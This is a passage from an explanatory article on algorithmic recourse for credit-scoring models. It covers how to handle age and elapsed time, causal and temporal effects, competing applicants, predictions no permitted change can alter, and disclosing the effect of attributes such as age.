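| 1 | 25 | 2 | 22.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 26 | 3 | 17.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 5 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 30 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Freezing age only makes the advice too cautious in this model, but it could make the advice fail in a model that favors the young. Suppose the applicant started from the same score, but each year of age subtracted 0.04 points. A search that froze age would recommend closing both loans and waiting 1.7 years. The score would then be −0.07, and the lender would refuse again. Approval would take about 2.1 years.

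### One clock for the whole plan

A generator can avoid these errors by keeping a single clock. If a plan lasts $\tau$ years, the final row is

$$x'=x+a+\tau c,$$

where $x$ is the factual, $a$ contains the changes that the person makes, and $c$ is 1 for every feature that counts years and 0 for the rest. The generator searches over $a$ and $\tau$. Age is not in the action set, so no recommendation can include it, but it still has the right value when the model scores the row.

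For each candidate plan, the software does the following:

1. It looks up how long each action takes.
2. It sets $\tau$ to the time between the start of the first action and the end of the last, plus any deliberate waiting.
3. It adds $\tau$ to every time-driven feature, and restarts any count that an action resets, such as years in the job after a change of employer.
4. It runs the model and the plausibility check on the resulting row.

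The second step avoids counting the same years twice when actions overlap.

The penalty for waiting should also depend on $\tau$ alone. With the spreads used earlier, a distance that sums absolute changes adds 0.10 for a year of age and 0.33 for a year of account history, so one year of waiting adds 0.43. The total would be higher if the lender added another column that counted years. A single penalty per year avoids counting the same year more than once.

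A conditional plausibility check should use the person's age at the end of the plan. Suppose the applicant starts a four-year degree at 24. The resulting income may be rare at 24 but ordinary at 28, so a check at the starting age would wrongly reject it. For a 63-year-old with a four-year plan, the same check could wrongly accept a full-time salary, which is probably less common at 67. Each intermediate state in a trajectory should also be checked at the age the person would have reached by then.

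### When one change causes another

The clock accounts only for features that change with time. Other features change because the person has changed something else. Karimi and colleagues represent these effects with a *structural causal model*, in which each feature has an equation that calculates it from its direct causes and a background term for everything the model leaves out.

In their salary example, the equation for the bank balance is

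$$\text{balance}=0.3\times\text{salary}+u.$$

The effect of a raise from $75,000 to $85,000 takes three steps to calculate.

1. *Abduction* finds the background term. The applicant has $25,000, and 0.3 × 75,000 is 22,500, so $u$ is 2,500.
2. *Action* replaces the salary with $85,000.
3. *Prediction* recalculates everything that depends on salary. The balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000.

This is just enough for approval when combined with the new salary. An *intervention* is an action that sets a feature and lets its effects follow.

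Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the interventions that take the least effort instead of the nearest approved row. The two searches can give considerably different results. In the example, the nearest approved row keeps the salary at $75,000 and raises the balance by $5,000. It is closer to the applicant's present row than the row with the salary raise, but reaching it takes about twice as much effort when each change is divided by the feature's range. They also prove that, if the causal model is correct, the least-effort interventions never take more effort than actions copied from the nearest counterfactual.

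The comparison used German credit records for 50 people whom the model had classed as risky. Copying the nearest counterfactual took 39% more effort on average than the other approach with a logistic regression, and 65% more with a decision tree. This measure counts ageing as effort, so some of the other approach's saving may come from shorter waits.

An intervention can replace a feature's usual causes or add to them. Someone who borrows $5,000 from family can keep saving 30% of their salary, so the loan and the savings both add to their balance. Elapsed time also adds to existing values, such as age and account years. A developer can therefore include it in the causal model as a cause of both, and let age affect other features. Age then becomes mutable but not actionable, like a credit score.

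These equations don't include how long a change takes, though. The extra $3,000 in the example is 30% of one year's additional pay, so it can't be in the bank on the day the raise begins.

*The Importance of Time in Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Beretta and Cinquini, 2023) attaches a response time to each causal link. In its example, college improves a person's skills, which raise their salary. A method that ignores time may recommend college because it has a large effect on skills, even though a training course would raise them sooner. More generally, Beretta and Cinquini expect such methods to favor features at the start of long causal chains.

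Their simplest remedy adds the duration of the slowest causal path to the cost of an action. A second version takes an average over all paths,

$$c_t=\frac{\sum_\pi w_\pi t_\pi}{\sum_\pi w_\pi},$$

where $t_\pi$ is the time that path $\pi$ takes and $w_\pi$ is the size of its effect. Suppose a direct effect of 0.6 takes one year and an indirect effect of 0.2 takes five. The slowest path gives five years, but the average is two, by which time most of the effect has appeared. The average makes less sense if one path helps and another hurts, because the weights then partly cancel.

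Time can also limit a person's options. Somebody who has to move house within two months needs the easiest action that works by then, even if a slower one would be better. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a longer work that includes this paper, nevertheless calls its treatment of time "shallow".

### Changing the past instead

An intervention overrides an equation and leaves everything before it alone. A *backtracking counterfactual* keeps all the equations and changes earlier conditions. The difference is easiest to see in an example from von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*:

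$$X=u_X,\qquad Y=X+u_Y,\qquad Z=X+Y+u_Z.$$

Suppose $X$ is 1, $Y$ is 2 and $Z$ is 2, so the background terms are 1, 1 and −1. If $Y$ had been 3, what would $X$ and $Z$ have been?

| Kind of counterfactual | Change | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Set Y to 3 and ignore its equation | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtracking | Raise $u_Y$ to 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtracking | Raise $u_X$ to 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
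| Backtracking | Raise both to 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

Backtracking has no single answer because different histories could have led to the same $Y$, so it needs a rule for preferring some histories, such as those closest to what happened. Psychology experiments suggest that people use both kinds of reasoning, depending on the context. von Kügelgen and colleagues regard them as suited to different tasks and quote the philosopher James Woodward, who considers backtracking important for diagnosis.

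One counterfactual is that the loan applicant would be approved with an account 7.7 years old. Interpreted as an intervention, it makes the account 6.7 years older overnight and leaves the applicant at 24. Under backtracking, the applicant must have opened the account at 16 or been born earlier. Both histories are coherent, but the applicant can't act on either.

*A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) presents BRACE, a method that uses backtracking to produce actionable explanations. To serve as advice, such an explanation would have to alter only conditions that the person can still change, which rules out a date of birth. Interventions that model the passage of time suit recourse better, because they start from the applicant's present situation and move forward.

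### When the population changes too

De Toni and colleagues study cases where the data follow a trend while the person carries out the advice. In their model, each feature depends on its causes, its own earlier value and random noise. They look for the change that takes the least effort and should lead to approval at a chosen future time.

"Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse" proves that nobody can calculate the best advice for a specific individual unless the process has no randomness, because the chance events that will affect that person haven't happened yet. Its method therefore aims for success on average among similar people. A fixed safety margin isn't enough, since for any margin there is a trend that eventually overcomes it. Giving the applicant new advice when they return doesn't solve the problem, because the new advice also takes time to carry out.

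The T-SAR algorithm forecasts what the person's features may be at a future date. It samples 20 possible futures, finds the one in which the current recommendation works worst, and adjusts the recommendation until it should succeed there too. It repeats this until no sampled future leads to a refusal.

De Toni and colleagues tested T-SAR on time series simulated from Adult, COMPAS (US criminal-justice records) and German-style loan data. They estimated the causal equations from data up to step 50 and averaged the results over ten runs. At each step, the table compares T-SAR with the best result from three methods that don't use forecasts, each run with a small and a large safety margin.

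| Dataset | Method | Step 50 | Step 60 | Step 70 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Best without a forecast | 99% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Adult | T-SAR | 98% | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| COMPAS | Best without a forecast | 100% | 94% | 96% | 87% |
| COMPAS | T-SAR | 100% | 100% | 99% | 78% |
| Loan | Best without a forecast | 92% | 65% | 66% | 39% |
| Loan | T-SAR | 82% | 89% | 84% | 72% |

Forecasting helped most on the loan data, where income followed a trend and T-SAR recommended changing it. But the standard deviation at step 100 was 41 percentage points, so some runs must have gone badly. On COMPAS, T-SAR did worse than the other versions at step 100 because it underestimated the trend. With perfect forecasts, its validity was 100% at every step on both datasets. The comparison slightly disadvantages T-SAR, since a lender could not know in advance which of the other six versions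 would do best.

People don't age normally in any of the three simulations. Age stays constant in Adult and COMPAS. In the loan data, the published equation halves the difference between a person's age and an average at each step, then adds a new random amount, so people can get younger. De Toni and colleagues acknowledge that some of their design choices may be unrealistic. The experiments are good evidence that trends can invalidate advice, but they don't test what happens when age advances with the time the changes take.

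### When other applicants follow advice as well

A lender with money for a fixed number of loans approves the applicants with the highest scores, so the threshold depends on who else applies. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025), four people apply for two places and the threshold is 0.51. The two who are rejected raise their scores to about 0.51 and apply again, but a newcomer has a higher score, so one of the two is rejected again.

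Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated this over 50 rounds. They started with 100 applicants, accepted 10 in each round and added between 8 and 12 newcomers. Their measure, *recourse reliability*, is the share of people who reached the previous threshold and were then accepted:

$$RR_t=\frac{\text{people who reached the old threshold and got in}}{\text{people who reached the old threshold}}.$$

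In one version, people either followed their advice exactly or did nothing. When about half of them or more acted and at least nine newcomers arrived each round, reliability fell close to zero. The threshold rarely stayed constant in any version. When it fell, the advice worked, but people had done more than they needed to.

Waiting is particularly weak advice when applicants compete with each other. Everybody in the loan model gains 0.24 points a year by waiting, so an applicant who only waits never overtakes another who does the same. If competition raised the threshold by 0.10 points a year, reaching it by waiting alone would take 9.6 years instead of 5.6.

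One response is to aim above the current threshold. Ceccon and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a system to choose a target score that should remain sufficient for a set period, so that people can return at any time within it. A second component finds a way for each person to reach the target. The training rewards advice that people can complete and that leads to acceptance, and penalizes large differences between the targets. In their simulations, the system balanced feasibility and validity better than existing methods. But they assume that features don't affect one another, so the simulations leave out the causal effects described above.

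Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, also decides who should receive advice at all. The method minimizes

$$C-\lambda V,$$

where $C$ is the average cost to the people initially refused, $V$ is the share of them accepted after the threshold moves, and $\lambda$ sets how much acceptance matters. In tests on four real and two synthetic datasets, personal targets could achieve higher acceptance at a higher cost. A single target for everyone was often the better bargain at low and medium levels of acceptance.

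Withholding advice can spare people wasted effort, but a lender may then say nothing to someone who could have reached the original threshold. That person might reasonably prefer to hear the odds and decide for themselves. The method also optimistically assumes that everyone who receives a recommendation carries it out.

### Which changes do people really make?

Most plausibility checks compare a counterfactual with people at one moment. *Longitudinal data* follow the same people over time, so they can show whether anybody has made a similar change. Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, measure this with

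$$L(x,x')=\min_{|I|=s}\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\in I}\lVert(x'-x)-D_i\rVert,$$

where $D_i$ is the change in person $i$'s features between two dates. The formula finds the $s$ recorded changes most like the proposed one and averages their distances from it.

Suppose the bank has records of its customers taken two years apart. Every customer has aged two years, and so has every account that stayed open. The nearest counterfactual from the gradient search made the applicant 4.7 years older and the account 2.1 years older. Before any scaling, the differences in these two features alone add up to at least 2.8 for every customer in the records. The measure can therefore detect inconsistent ageing without a rule about age.

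Asemota and Hooker's measure also has a weakness with age. It divides each feature by how much its changes vary, so that rare changes count for more. If every pair of records is exactly two years apart, the change in age doesn't vary, and a sensible three-year plan gets an enormous penalty. A developer can avoid this by comparing plans with records that cover a similar period, or by calculating age from elapsed time and using the measure only for the other features.

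They first applied the measure to hospital records with 1,350 features, using a model that predicted respiratory failure within four hours. DiCE generated ten counterfactuals for each of 229 patients at risk. When every feature could change, about half of the counterfactuals changed something immutable, such as the patient's religion, and 74% changed a feature that had never changed in the records. Fewer than a third of patients received a counterfactual made up only of changes seen at least once in the records. When only vital signs could change, every counterfactual was plausible by this standard, but only 120 patients received any.

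In the second experiment, Asemota and Hooker used the measure while generating counterfactuals for the Adult dataset. The dataset has no repeated observations, so they simulated people changing careers, gaining education and aging one to ten years. The table compares their method with a standard search at two income targets.

| Result | Standard, $30,000 | Longitudinal, $30,000 | Standard, $50,000 | Longitudinal, $50,000 |
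|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average validity | 96% | 90% | 93% | 53% |
| People with no valid counterfactual | 0% | 3% | 2% | 22% |
| Counterfactuals that change an immutable feature | 73% | 0% | 84% | 0% |

The zeros partly reflect the simulation, in which nobody's race or nationality changed. The method also did not strictly limit how much time could pass. One counterfactual aged a 37-year-old man to 53, although nobody in the simulation aged more than ten years.

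Asemota and Hooker point out that a recorded change may not have been intentional. Someone's income may have risen because their employer expanded, which doesn't show what another person can do. Records of people who received no advice may also be a poor guide to what people do after receiving it.

### Unknown causes and uncertain trends

The main objection to causal recourse is that developers rarely know the causal model. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) warns that a wrong model can lead to advice that takes too much effort or doesn't work. It offers two methods for incomplete knowledge. One averages over many possible versions of the model's equations. The other drops the equations and estimates how an action affects people similar to the applicant. Beretta and Cinquini note that both still need an expert to supply the causal graph, which shows which features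 affect which. Asemota and Hooker consider supplying this graph largely intractable for dozens or hundreds of features.

Forecasts are also hard to test. Banks have records of people who apply more than once, but De Toni and colleagues say these are usually proprietary, which prevented them from fully testing T-SAR in real conditions. A lender could run that test on its own records.

Updating age as time passes requires neither a forecast nor an estimated causal graph. A 24-year-old applicant will be 26 in two years, but their income then is unknown. A developer can therefore update age exactly and treat the rest as uncertain, for example by checking whether a plan still works under different causal graphs and rates of income growth. Fonseca and colleagues suggest measuring how often earlier advice led to acceptance and giving applicants an estimate of the uncertainty. Lenders can measure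 most of what this requires, including how many people reapply and how much their scores have improved.

Lenders can also reduce the uncertainty, since they choose when and how to update their models. Ganesh and colleagues argue that applicants shouldn't be solely responsible for keeping advice valid. When several new models would perform about equally well, the lender can pick one that still approves people who followed the old advice. This protects applicants only at that lender, and only if the lender keeps its commitment to do so.

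## What if no permitted change reaches the target?

The advice so far assumes that some permitted change would lead to approval, but for some applicants none would. Suppose the loan applicant can't raise their income and needs the money within a year. If each loan takes a year to pay off, the best they can do is close one. That gives a score of −0.60, so the lender will refuse any application they could make in that time.

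A person's *reachable set* contains every row they can reach through permitted changes. If the model gives the same result for every row in that set, the person has a *fixed prediction*. Whether a prediction is fixed depends on the rules as well as the model. With two years to act, the same applicant could close both loans and reach a score of 0.14.

### A failed search is not a proof

When DiCE finds nothing, it reports that it found no counterfactuals and suggests trying different parameters. A developer can't tell from this message whether the person has a fixed prediction, the search missed an answer or the software has a bug. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction Without Preclusion*, therefore propose a separate test called recourse verification, which gives one of three answers:

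- *Yes* means that the model approves at least one reachable row.
- *No* means that the model refuses every reachable row.
- *Undecided* means that the model refuses every row checked so far, but the list is incomplete.

A plausibility limit can make even an exhaustive search wrongly report that no permitted change reaches the target. The exact solver that Budde and colleagues used succeeded more often when they removed this limit, so some people had a permitted route that the limit had excluded. A developer should therefore test for fixed predictions without the limit and apply it only when choosing what to recommend.

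### Listing every reachable row

The test starts from rules about how features can change. Some rules concern one feature, while others link several.

| Rule | Example | Links features? |
|---|---|---|
| Immutability | The number of dependents stays the same | No |
| Direction | "Has applied before" can change only from no to yes | No |
| Whole numbers | The number of accounts is a whole number up to 10 | No |
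| Categories | Becoming married means no longer being single | Yes |
| Implication | A person without a job works zero hours | Yes |
| Elapsed time | Two more years of account history add two years of age | Yes |

Kothari and colleagues build the reachable set by solving the same problem repeatedly:

1. A mixed-integer solver finds the smallest permitted change to the person's row.
2. The software adds the resulting row to the list.
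3. It adds a rule that excludes this change, then runs the solver again.
4. It stops when the solver proves that no permitted change remains.

The number of rows grows exponentially with the number of features, so the software first splits the features into groups that can change independently. Suppose the loan applicant could have any of three incomes, could have two, one or no open loans, and could wait zero, one or two years. Age and account years form one group because they rise together, while income and loans each form their own. The software lists three options per group, nine in total, and combines them into 27 rows. If paying off a loan takes a year, loans belong in the same group as age and account years.

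The finished list doesn't depend on the model, so a lender can reuse it to test any model, including ones whose inner workings it can't see. Sometimes the model's error rate is enough to show that an applicant has a route to approval. Suppose 1,000 people in the data repaid their loans, and the applicant can reach the rows of 150 of them. Any model that wrongly refuses fewer than 150 of the 1,000 must approve at least one of those rows. This shortcut needs a dataset with many real people whose rows the applicant can reach.

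### Reapplicants over 60

Maximizing a model's accuracy can leave people with no permitted change that reaches the target. Kothari and colleagues show this with an invented dataset of 150 people and two yes-or-no features.

| Applied before | Aged 60 or over | Didn't repay | Repaid | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 25 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 11 | 25 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 12 | 25 | Approve |
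| Yes | Yes | 27 | 15 | Refuse |

Both features can change only from no to yes. A reapplicant over 60 can therefore reach only their own row, which the model refuses. This affects 42 people, 15 of whom would have repaid. The model makes 48 mistakes, whereas approving everyone would make 60, so training for accuracy alone favors refusing them.

A person's prediction can also be fixed even when they can change some of their attributes. In a similar example from Cheon and colleagues, applicants over 60 can increase their savings, but the most accurate model rejects them however much they save.

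### Three credit datasets

In 2023, Kothari and colleagues tested logistic regression, XGBoost and random forests on three public credit datasets, converting continuous features into bands or yes-or-no conditions. They used only rules they considered true of everyone. The table shows the share of refused people whose prediction was fixed.

| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
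|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The HELOC data has no age column, so age can't directly explain its results. The rules fixed an outside risk score and the record of past delinquencies. If the risk score works like a credit score, paying off debts would improve it, so some people the test counted as having no route may have one. But the rules also left out personal circumstances, and including them would increase the number of people without a route. Kothari and colleagues recommend using such an audit to flag harmful models, not to certify safe ones.

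The complete lists also showed how often ordinary generators fail. Among people whom an XGBoost model rejected on the HELOC dataset, DiCE recommended an impossible change to 42.1% and failed to find an available one for 21.1%. Only 15.2% received a recommendation they could follow, although 77.7% could have reached approval through permitted changes.

Most of the impossible changes broke rules that link features. HELOC has separate columns for whether a person uses at least 10%, 20% and 50% of their credit limit. Somebody using 60% has a yes in all three. A search that treats the columns independently can change the middle one to no without changing the others, which describes a person who uses at least half of their limit but less than a fifth.

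Kothari and colleagues measured the effect by running Ustun and colleagues' integer-programming solver under increasingly strict rules. The table shows how often people in the HELOC dataset who were refused by a logistic regression model appeared to have a route to approval.

| Rules | Apparent route |
|---|---|
| Immutability and whole numbers | 99.9% |
| Direction rules added | 85.9% |
| All rules, checked with complete reachable sets | 77.8% |

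With the simplest rules, 95.5% of refused people received a change that broke at least one of the full rules, and even with direction rules, 41.1% did.

Leaving out a rule that links attributes usually makes too many changes look possible, but it can also make a reachable target look unreachable. On the German credit dataset, the solver missed an available route to approval for 1.3% of refused people. A person who spends another year at the same address also gets a year older, but the solver couldn't represent this link, so it may have missed approvals that depended on the extra year of age.

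### Between one easy change and none

A person without a fixed prediction may still need several changes at once. Cheon and colleagues measure this with a *responsiveness score*, the share of permitted changes to one feature that lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\big(f(x')=\text{approve}\mid x'\in R_j(x)\big),$$

where $R_j(x)$ contains the rows reachable by changing feature $j$, along with anything that changes as a result.

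In one example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve them with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because no permitted action changes it.

If every feature scores 0, the person either has a fixed prediction or needs to change several features together. Among people refused by logistic regression on HELOC, 59.0% could not succeed by changing a single feature. This included 36.8% who could succeed by changing several features and 22.2% who had a fixed prediction. Testing features one at a time would wrongly suggest that the 36.8% had no way to succeed.

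The scores also showed irregular routes to approval. An XGBoost model would approve one applicant, who was using 99% of their available credit, if they cut this to 66% but not if they cut it to 55%. It would approve another applicant, who earned 4,100 a month, only if their income fell by at least 581. Such routes exist in the model, but a lender would have trouble defending them as advice.

### Continuous features

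A solver can't list every possible income, so Kothari and colleagues' method can't prove that a prediction is fixed when features are continuous. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, test a random sample of reachable rows instead. If the model refuses all $n$ of them, a developer can conclude that fewer than a share $\tau$ of permitted changes work, with a risk of error of at most $\alpha$, provided that

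$$n>\frac{\log\alpha}{\log(1-\tau)}.$$

For $\tau=10\%$ and $\alpha=5\%$, this requires 29 rows. For $\tau=1\%$, it requires 299.

Finding no route in a sample is weaker than proving that none exists, because a person needs only one. In the credit example, the approvals around 66% span reductions from 65.1% to 67.7%. If that were the applicant's only route, it would make up about 2.6% of the permitted reductions, and a sample of 29 would miss it 46% of the time. A developer should therefore follow a negative result with a targeted search before treating the prediction as fixed.

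Whether a permitted change reaches the target also depends on the limits for each feature. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) studies models that predict from examples supplied with each query, without retraining. It shows that everyone can reach the target if all features are unbounded and at least one is actionable, but that some people may be unable to if features are bounded and at least one is immutable. In the invented loan model, an applicant who can only change their income needs a raise of 26.8 thousand, so their prediction is fixed if the largest permitted raise is 20 thousand. If raises of up to 100 thousand are permitted, 73% of them reach the target. A loose limit can therefore make a prediction look changeable when changing it would take a raise that nobody will get.

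Cheon, Stewart and colleagues suggest repeating the test under each set of rules that people consider reasonable. If the prediction is fixed under all of them, disagreement about the rules doesn't affect the conclusion. To find what fixes a prediction, they relax one rule at a time and measure how many more changes succeed.

One study relaxed the rules one at a time for a model that predicted whether 29,400 defendants in New York State would be arrested again within three years. The test let criminal history fall to zero, which is impossible for real defendants, to show whether the model would respond to a clean record. No permitted change altered the prediction for 5,084 people. Letting age at release or drug-abuser status change had the largest effect, so these features were keeping many predictions fixed. But relaxing one rule at a time can miss a cause, because if either feature alone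 is enough to keep a prediction fixed, changing only one of them has no effect.

### Whole groups without a route

Checking the people in a dataset for fixed predictions can miss others who apply later. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) look for confined regions, which are ranges of feature values within which everyone has a fixed prediction.

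The loan model shows how such a proof works. Suppose a lender treats open loans as the only changeable feature, and consider everyone aged 25 or under who earns at most 30 thousand and has an account no more than 2 years old. Nobody can have fewer than zero loans, so the highest possible score is

$$0.05(30-30)+0.04(25-40)+0.20(2-2)-0.5(0-1)=-0.10.$$

The lender will refuse everyone in this region, including people it has never seen. ReVer, a method by Lawless and colleagues, searches for the largest region for which this can be proved. It relies on Farkas' lemma, which states that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted combination of them gives a contradiction. Here, combining the limits on each feature using the model's weights gives a score below the threshold.

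Lawless and colleagues divided the possible HELOC applicants into 155 regions by their fixed features. An audit of people in the training data concluded that everyone had a route to the target in 91.6% of the regions, but this was true in only 54.2%. Their method, ReVer, took less than five seconds on average across their datasets, but it works only for linear classifiers. It also describes regions as simple ranges, so it may need many regions to cover everyone affected.

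It also needs no personal data, so outsiders can audit a published scoring system. Lawless and colleagues tested a sentencing risk score from Pennsylvania, holding only age and gender fixed. They found two groups that could never count as low-risk, whatever their criminal history. According to Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, the same score predicts reoffending for every male defendant under 21. Periodic audits by outside experts had not detected this.

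Lawless and colleagues also cite a model for allocating donated livers in the United Kingdom that excluded young patients from transplants no matter how ill they were. In both cases, better advice would not help the individual.

### Choosing or changing the model

A lender can sometimes reduce the number of fixed predictions without losing accuracy. On HELOC, XGBoost and the random forest had almost the same test AUC, 0.788 and 0.785. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random person who repaid above a random person who didn't. Choosing XGBoost over the random forest would have lowered the share of refused people without a route from 31.3% to 22.3%.

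On the other two datasets, higher AUC came with more fixed predictions. On German credit, the random forest had the highest AUC, 0.794 compared with 0.760 for logistic regression, but it left nearly four times as large a share of refused people without a route. On Give Me Some Credit, the random forest almost eliminated fixed predictions, but its AUC was 0.793 compared with 0.844.

The type of model is also a poor guide to how many people will have fixed predictions. When Cheon and colleagues trained XGBoost on HELOC, 53.1% of refused people had a fixed prediction, compared with 22.3% in the earlier study. Their figures for logistic regression and random forests matched that study exactly, so the difference probably comes from how they trained XGBoost, not from the rules. A lender therefore has to audit the particular model it plans to use. It could also consider the share of fixed predictions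 when choosing the model's settings.

Dropping a feature is another option. In the example with reapplicants over 60, if either column is removed, the most accurate decision is to approve everyone. This restores access for the 42 people but raises the number of mistakes from 48 to 60. With real data, a feature such as the age of an account can partly stand in for the applicant's age, so dropping the age column may not remove its influence. Redefining a column, as Ustun and colleagues suggested for old defaults, can lose less accuracy. If the lender recorded only applications from the past year, a reapplicant over 60 could wait for the record to expire.

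The apparent loss of accuracy may also be misleading. Kothari and colleagues point out that lenders observe repayment only for people they approve. Someone who is permanently refused can therefore never produce evidence that the refusal was wrong.

### Training a model to rely less on age

*Counterfactual Training*, from January 2026, tries to reduce a model's dependence on immutable features during training. It repeatedly generates counterfactuals, compares them with real rows from the target class and penalizes the model when the two differ. Before each comparison, it copies the counterfactual's values for immutable features into the real row, so those features add nothing to the penalty. Training then has to make the counterfactuals plausible through the other features.

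The paper proves that this lowers a linear classifier's relative sensitivity to the protected feature when the features are normally distributed and uncorrelated within each class. Age usually correlates with income and account history, so the proof doesn't cover most lending data.

The experiments used neural networks and protected an age variable in four tabular datasets. They estimated sensitivity with integrated gradients, which add up the model's response to a feature as a row moves from a random starting point to its actual values. The table compares standard training with counterfactual training. Cost is the average distance to a valid counterfactual when age can't change.

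| Dataset | Sensitivity to age | Change in cost | Valid counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.74 → 0.48 | Not significant | 99% → 70% |
| California housing | 0.05 → 0.04 | −44% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit-card default | 0.20 → 0.00 | +18% | 100% → 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.16 → 0.71 | −66% | 100% → 97% |

Lower sensitivity to age did not reliably make recourse easier. On credit-card defaults, the model stopped responding to age, but the remaining changes became larger and fewer searches succeeded. On Give Me Some Credit, sensitivity to age rose more than fourfold, while the required changes shrank by two thirds. The paper suggests that the data may violate the proof's assumptions, that other parts of the training may outweigh the protection, or that the starting point for the sensitivity measure may not suit this dataset. The California result is barely relevant to human age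 because that dataset records the age of houses.

The lower validity doesn't show that more people had fixed predictions, because the experiments used gradient searches with a limited number of steps. Checking reachable sets before and after training would directly determine whether more people had fixed predictions.

### Unequal routes between groups

Two groups can have the same refusal rate but very different chances of changing the outcome. The 24-year-old loan applicant needs a raise of 26.8 thousand, but a 40-year-old with the same finances needs only 14 thousand. If neither can get a raise of more than 20 thousand and nothing else can change, only the older applicant can be approved.

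Comparing the average cost of successful recommendations would miss this difference, because people without a route have no cost to include. In Budde and colleagues' results, when people could act on one feature instead of four, the share with a valid recommendation fell from 95.9% to 22.0%, but the average cost of the remaining recommendations rose only from 0.057 to 0.077. An audit should first compare the share of each group that has no route, then compare costs among the rest.

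Ezzeddine and colleagues (2026) try to equalize recourse through the generator. They use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many changes and learns from the rewards they earn. The rewards cover three kinds of fairness:

- *Individual fairness* requires similar people to receive similar recommendations.
- *Group fairness* requires groups to have comparable chances of reaching the target and comparable numbers of options to choose from.
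- *Hybrid fairness* combines the individual and group requirements.

The method also rewards small, plausible changes. Ezzeddine and colleagues report that it achieved individual and group fairness in tests on three benchmark datasets while preserving proximity and plausibility.

This can correct unfairness from the generator, such as offering one group a single difficult option when easier ones exist. It can't reduce the raise the 24-year-old needs, because the model determines that amount. A generator could equalize the two recommendations by recommending 26.8 thousand to the 40-year-old as well, but this would burden one applicant without helping the other. Ezzeddine and colleagues design their method for a model that is already fair. When the model itself gives one group fixed predictions, the lender has to change the model or let someone override its decision.

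## Should the explanation mention age when age decided the outcome?

Someone who cannot change their prediction has no use for advice, but may still want to know why the lender refused them and whether to object. Wachter and colleagues give explanations three purposes: to help a person understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show what they could change to get a different result. An explanation should mention age for the first two purposes but not for the third. The table applies this to the 24-year-old loan applicant.

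| Purpose | May the explanation change age? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Yes | At 40, with the same finances, you would have needed a raise of 14 thousand instead of 26.8 thousand |
| Contest | Yes | The decision depended on your age, which our records give as 24 |
| Alter | Only by the time that the plan takes | Close both loans over the next two years, then reapply |

An applicant can contest a decision because the lender's data are wrong. Suppose the applicant is 42 but a clerk reversed the digits and entered 24. The correct score is −0.62, not −1.34, and the necessary raise falls from 26.8 to 12.4 thousand. Advice that holds age fixed at 24 would not draw attention to the error. Wachter and colleagues point out that a company may hold tens of thousands of items about one person, who can't easily check them for errors without knowing which ones mattered.

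An applicant can also accept the data but object to how the lender used them. If an employee then reconsiders the case without the software, an explanation of the first decision has little practical effect, as Wachter and colleagues observe. If the software still plays a part, the explanation can help the applicant identify a doubtful inference, such as the assumption that younger people repay less reliably.

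### What advice cannot reveal

A lender that gives only actionable explanations can hide discrimination, and the loan model shows how completely. A hypothetical second lender ignores age and requires the other three terms in the score to total at least 0.64. The table shows the raise each lender would require from two people with the applicant's finances.

| Applicant's age | First lender, which uses age | Second lender, which ignores age |
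|---|---|---|
| 24 | 26.8 thousand | 26.8 thousand |
| 40 | 14.0 thousand | 26.8 thousand |

The 24-year-old would get the same immediate options from both lenders, for every combination of income, loans and account history. More counterfactuals wouldn't help, because they all describe how the model treats 24-year-olds. Only advice to wait would differ, since the first lender would approve the applicant after 5.6 years and the second after 6.7. Someone who hears from only one lender can't make that comparison.

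The law-school example has the same problem, although Wachter and colleagues let race change. The counterfactuals for the three white students changed only their exam scores, so those students would have had no sign that the model used race.

Holding an attribute fixed can also leave the lender with no counterfactual to offer. Altmeyer and colleagues demonstrate their software on a model with two features, and when they fix one, the search fails to reach the target. If the lender gave only actionable explanations, an applicant in that position would receive none, even though the fixed attribute may be the main reason for the refusal.

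### A second explanation

The lender can avoid this by giving two explanations, one listing steps to take and another, clearly labelled, disclosing the effect of attributes the applicant can't change. The simplest disclosure would be the nearest age at which the model approves the applicant, 57.5. But an attribute can matter a great deal without reversing the decision. Suppose that, instead of age, a yes-or-no attribute lowers the applicant's score by 0.64 points. Switching it gives a score of −0.70, which is still a refusal. A test that checks only whether the decision changes would miss the attribute, even though it adds 12.8 thousand to the raise the applicant needs.

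A disclosure should therefore report the change in the score or in what the applicant has to do, even if the decision stays the same. For age, it also needs a comparison age. At 24, the applicant needs 4.8 thousand more in income than at 30, and 12.8 thousand more than at 40. A lender could make the effect look small by choosing 30, so a regulator or an industry standard should set the comparison age.

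Some applicants may mistake the disclosure for advice, since Tešić and Hahn found that counterfactuals make people more willing to recommend the changes described. The label should therefore state that the age comparison describes the model and is not advice. Lenders may resist the disclosure because it reveals more of the model.

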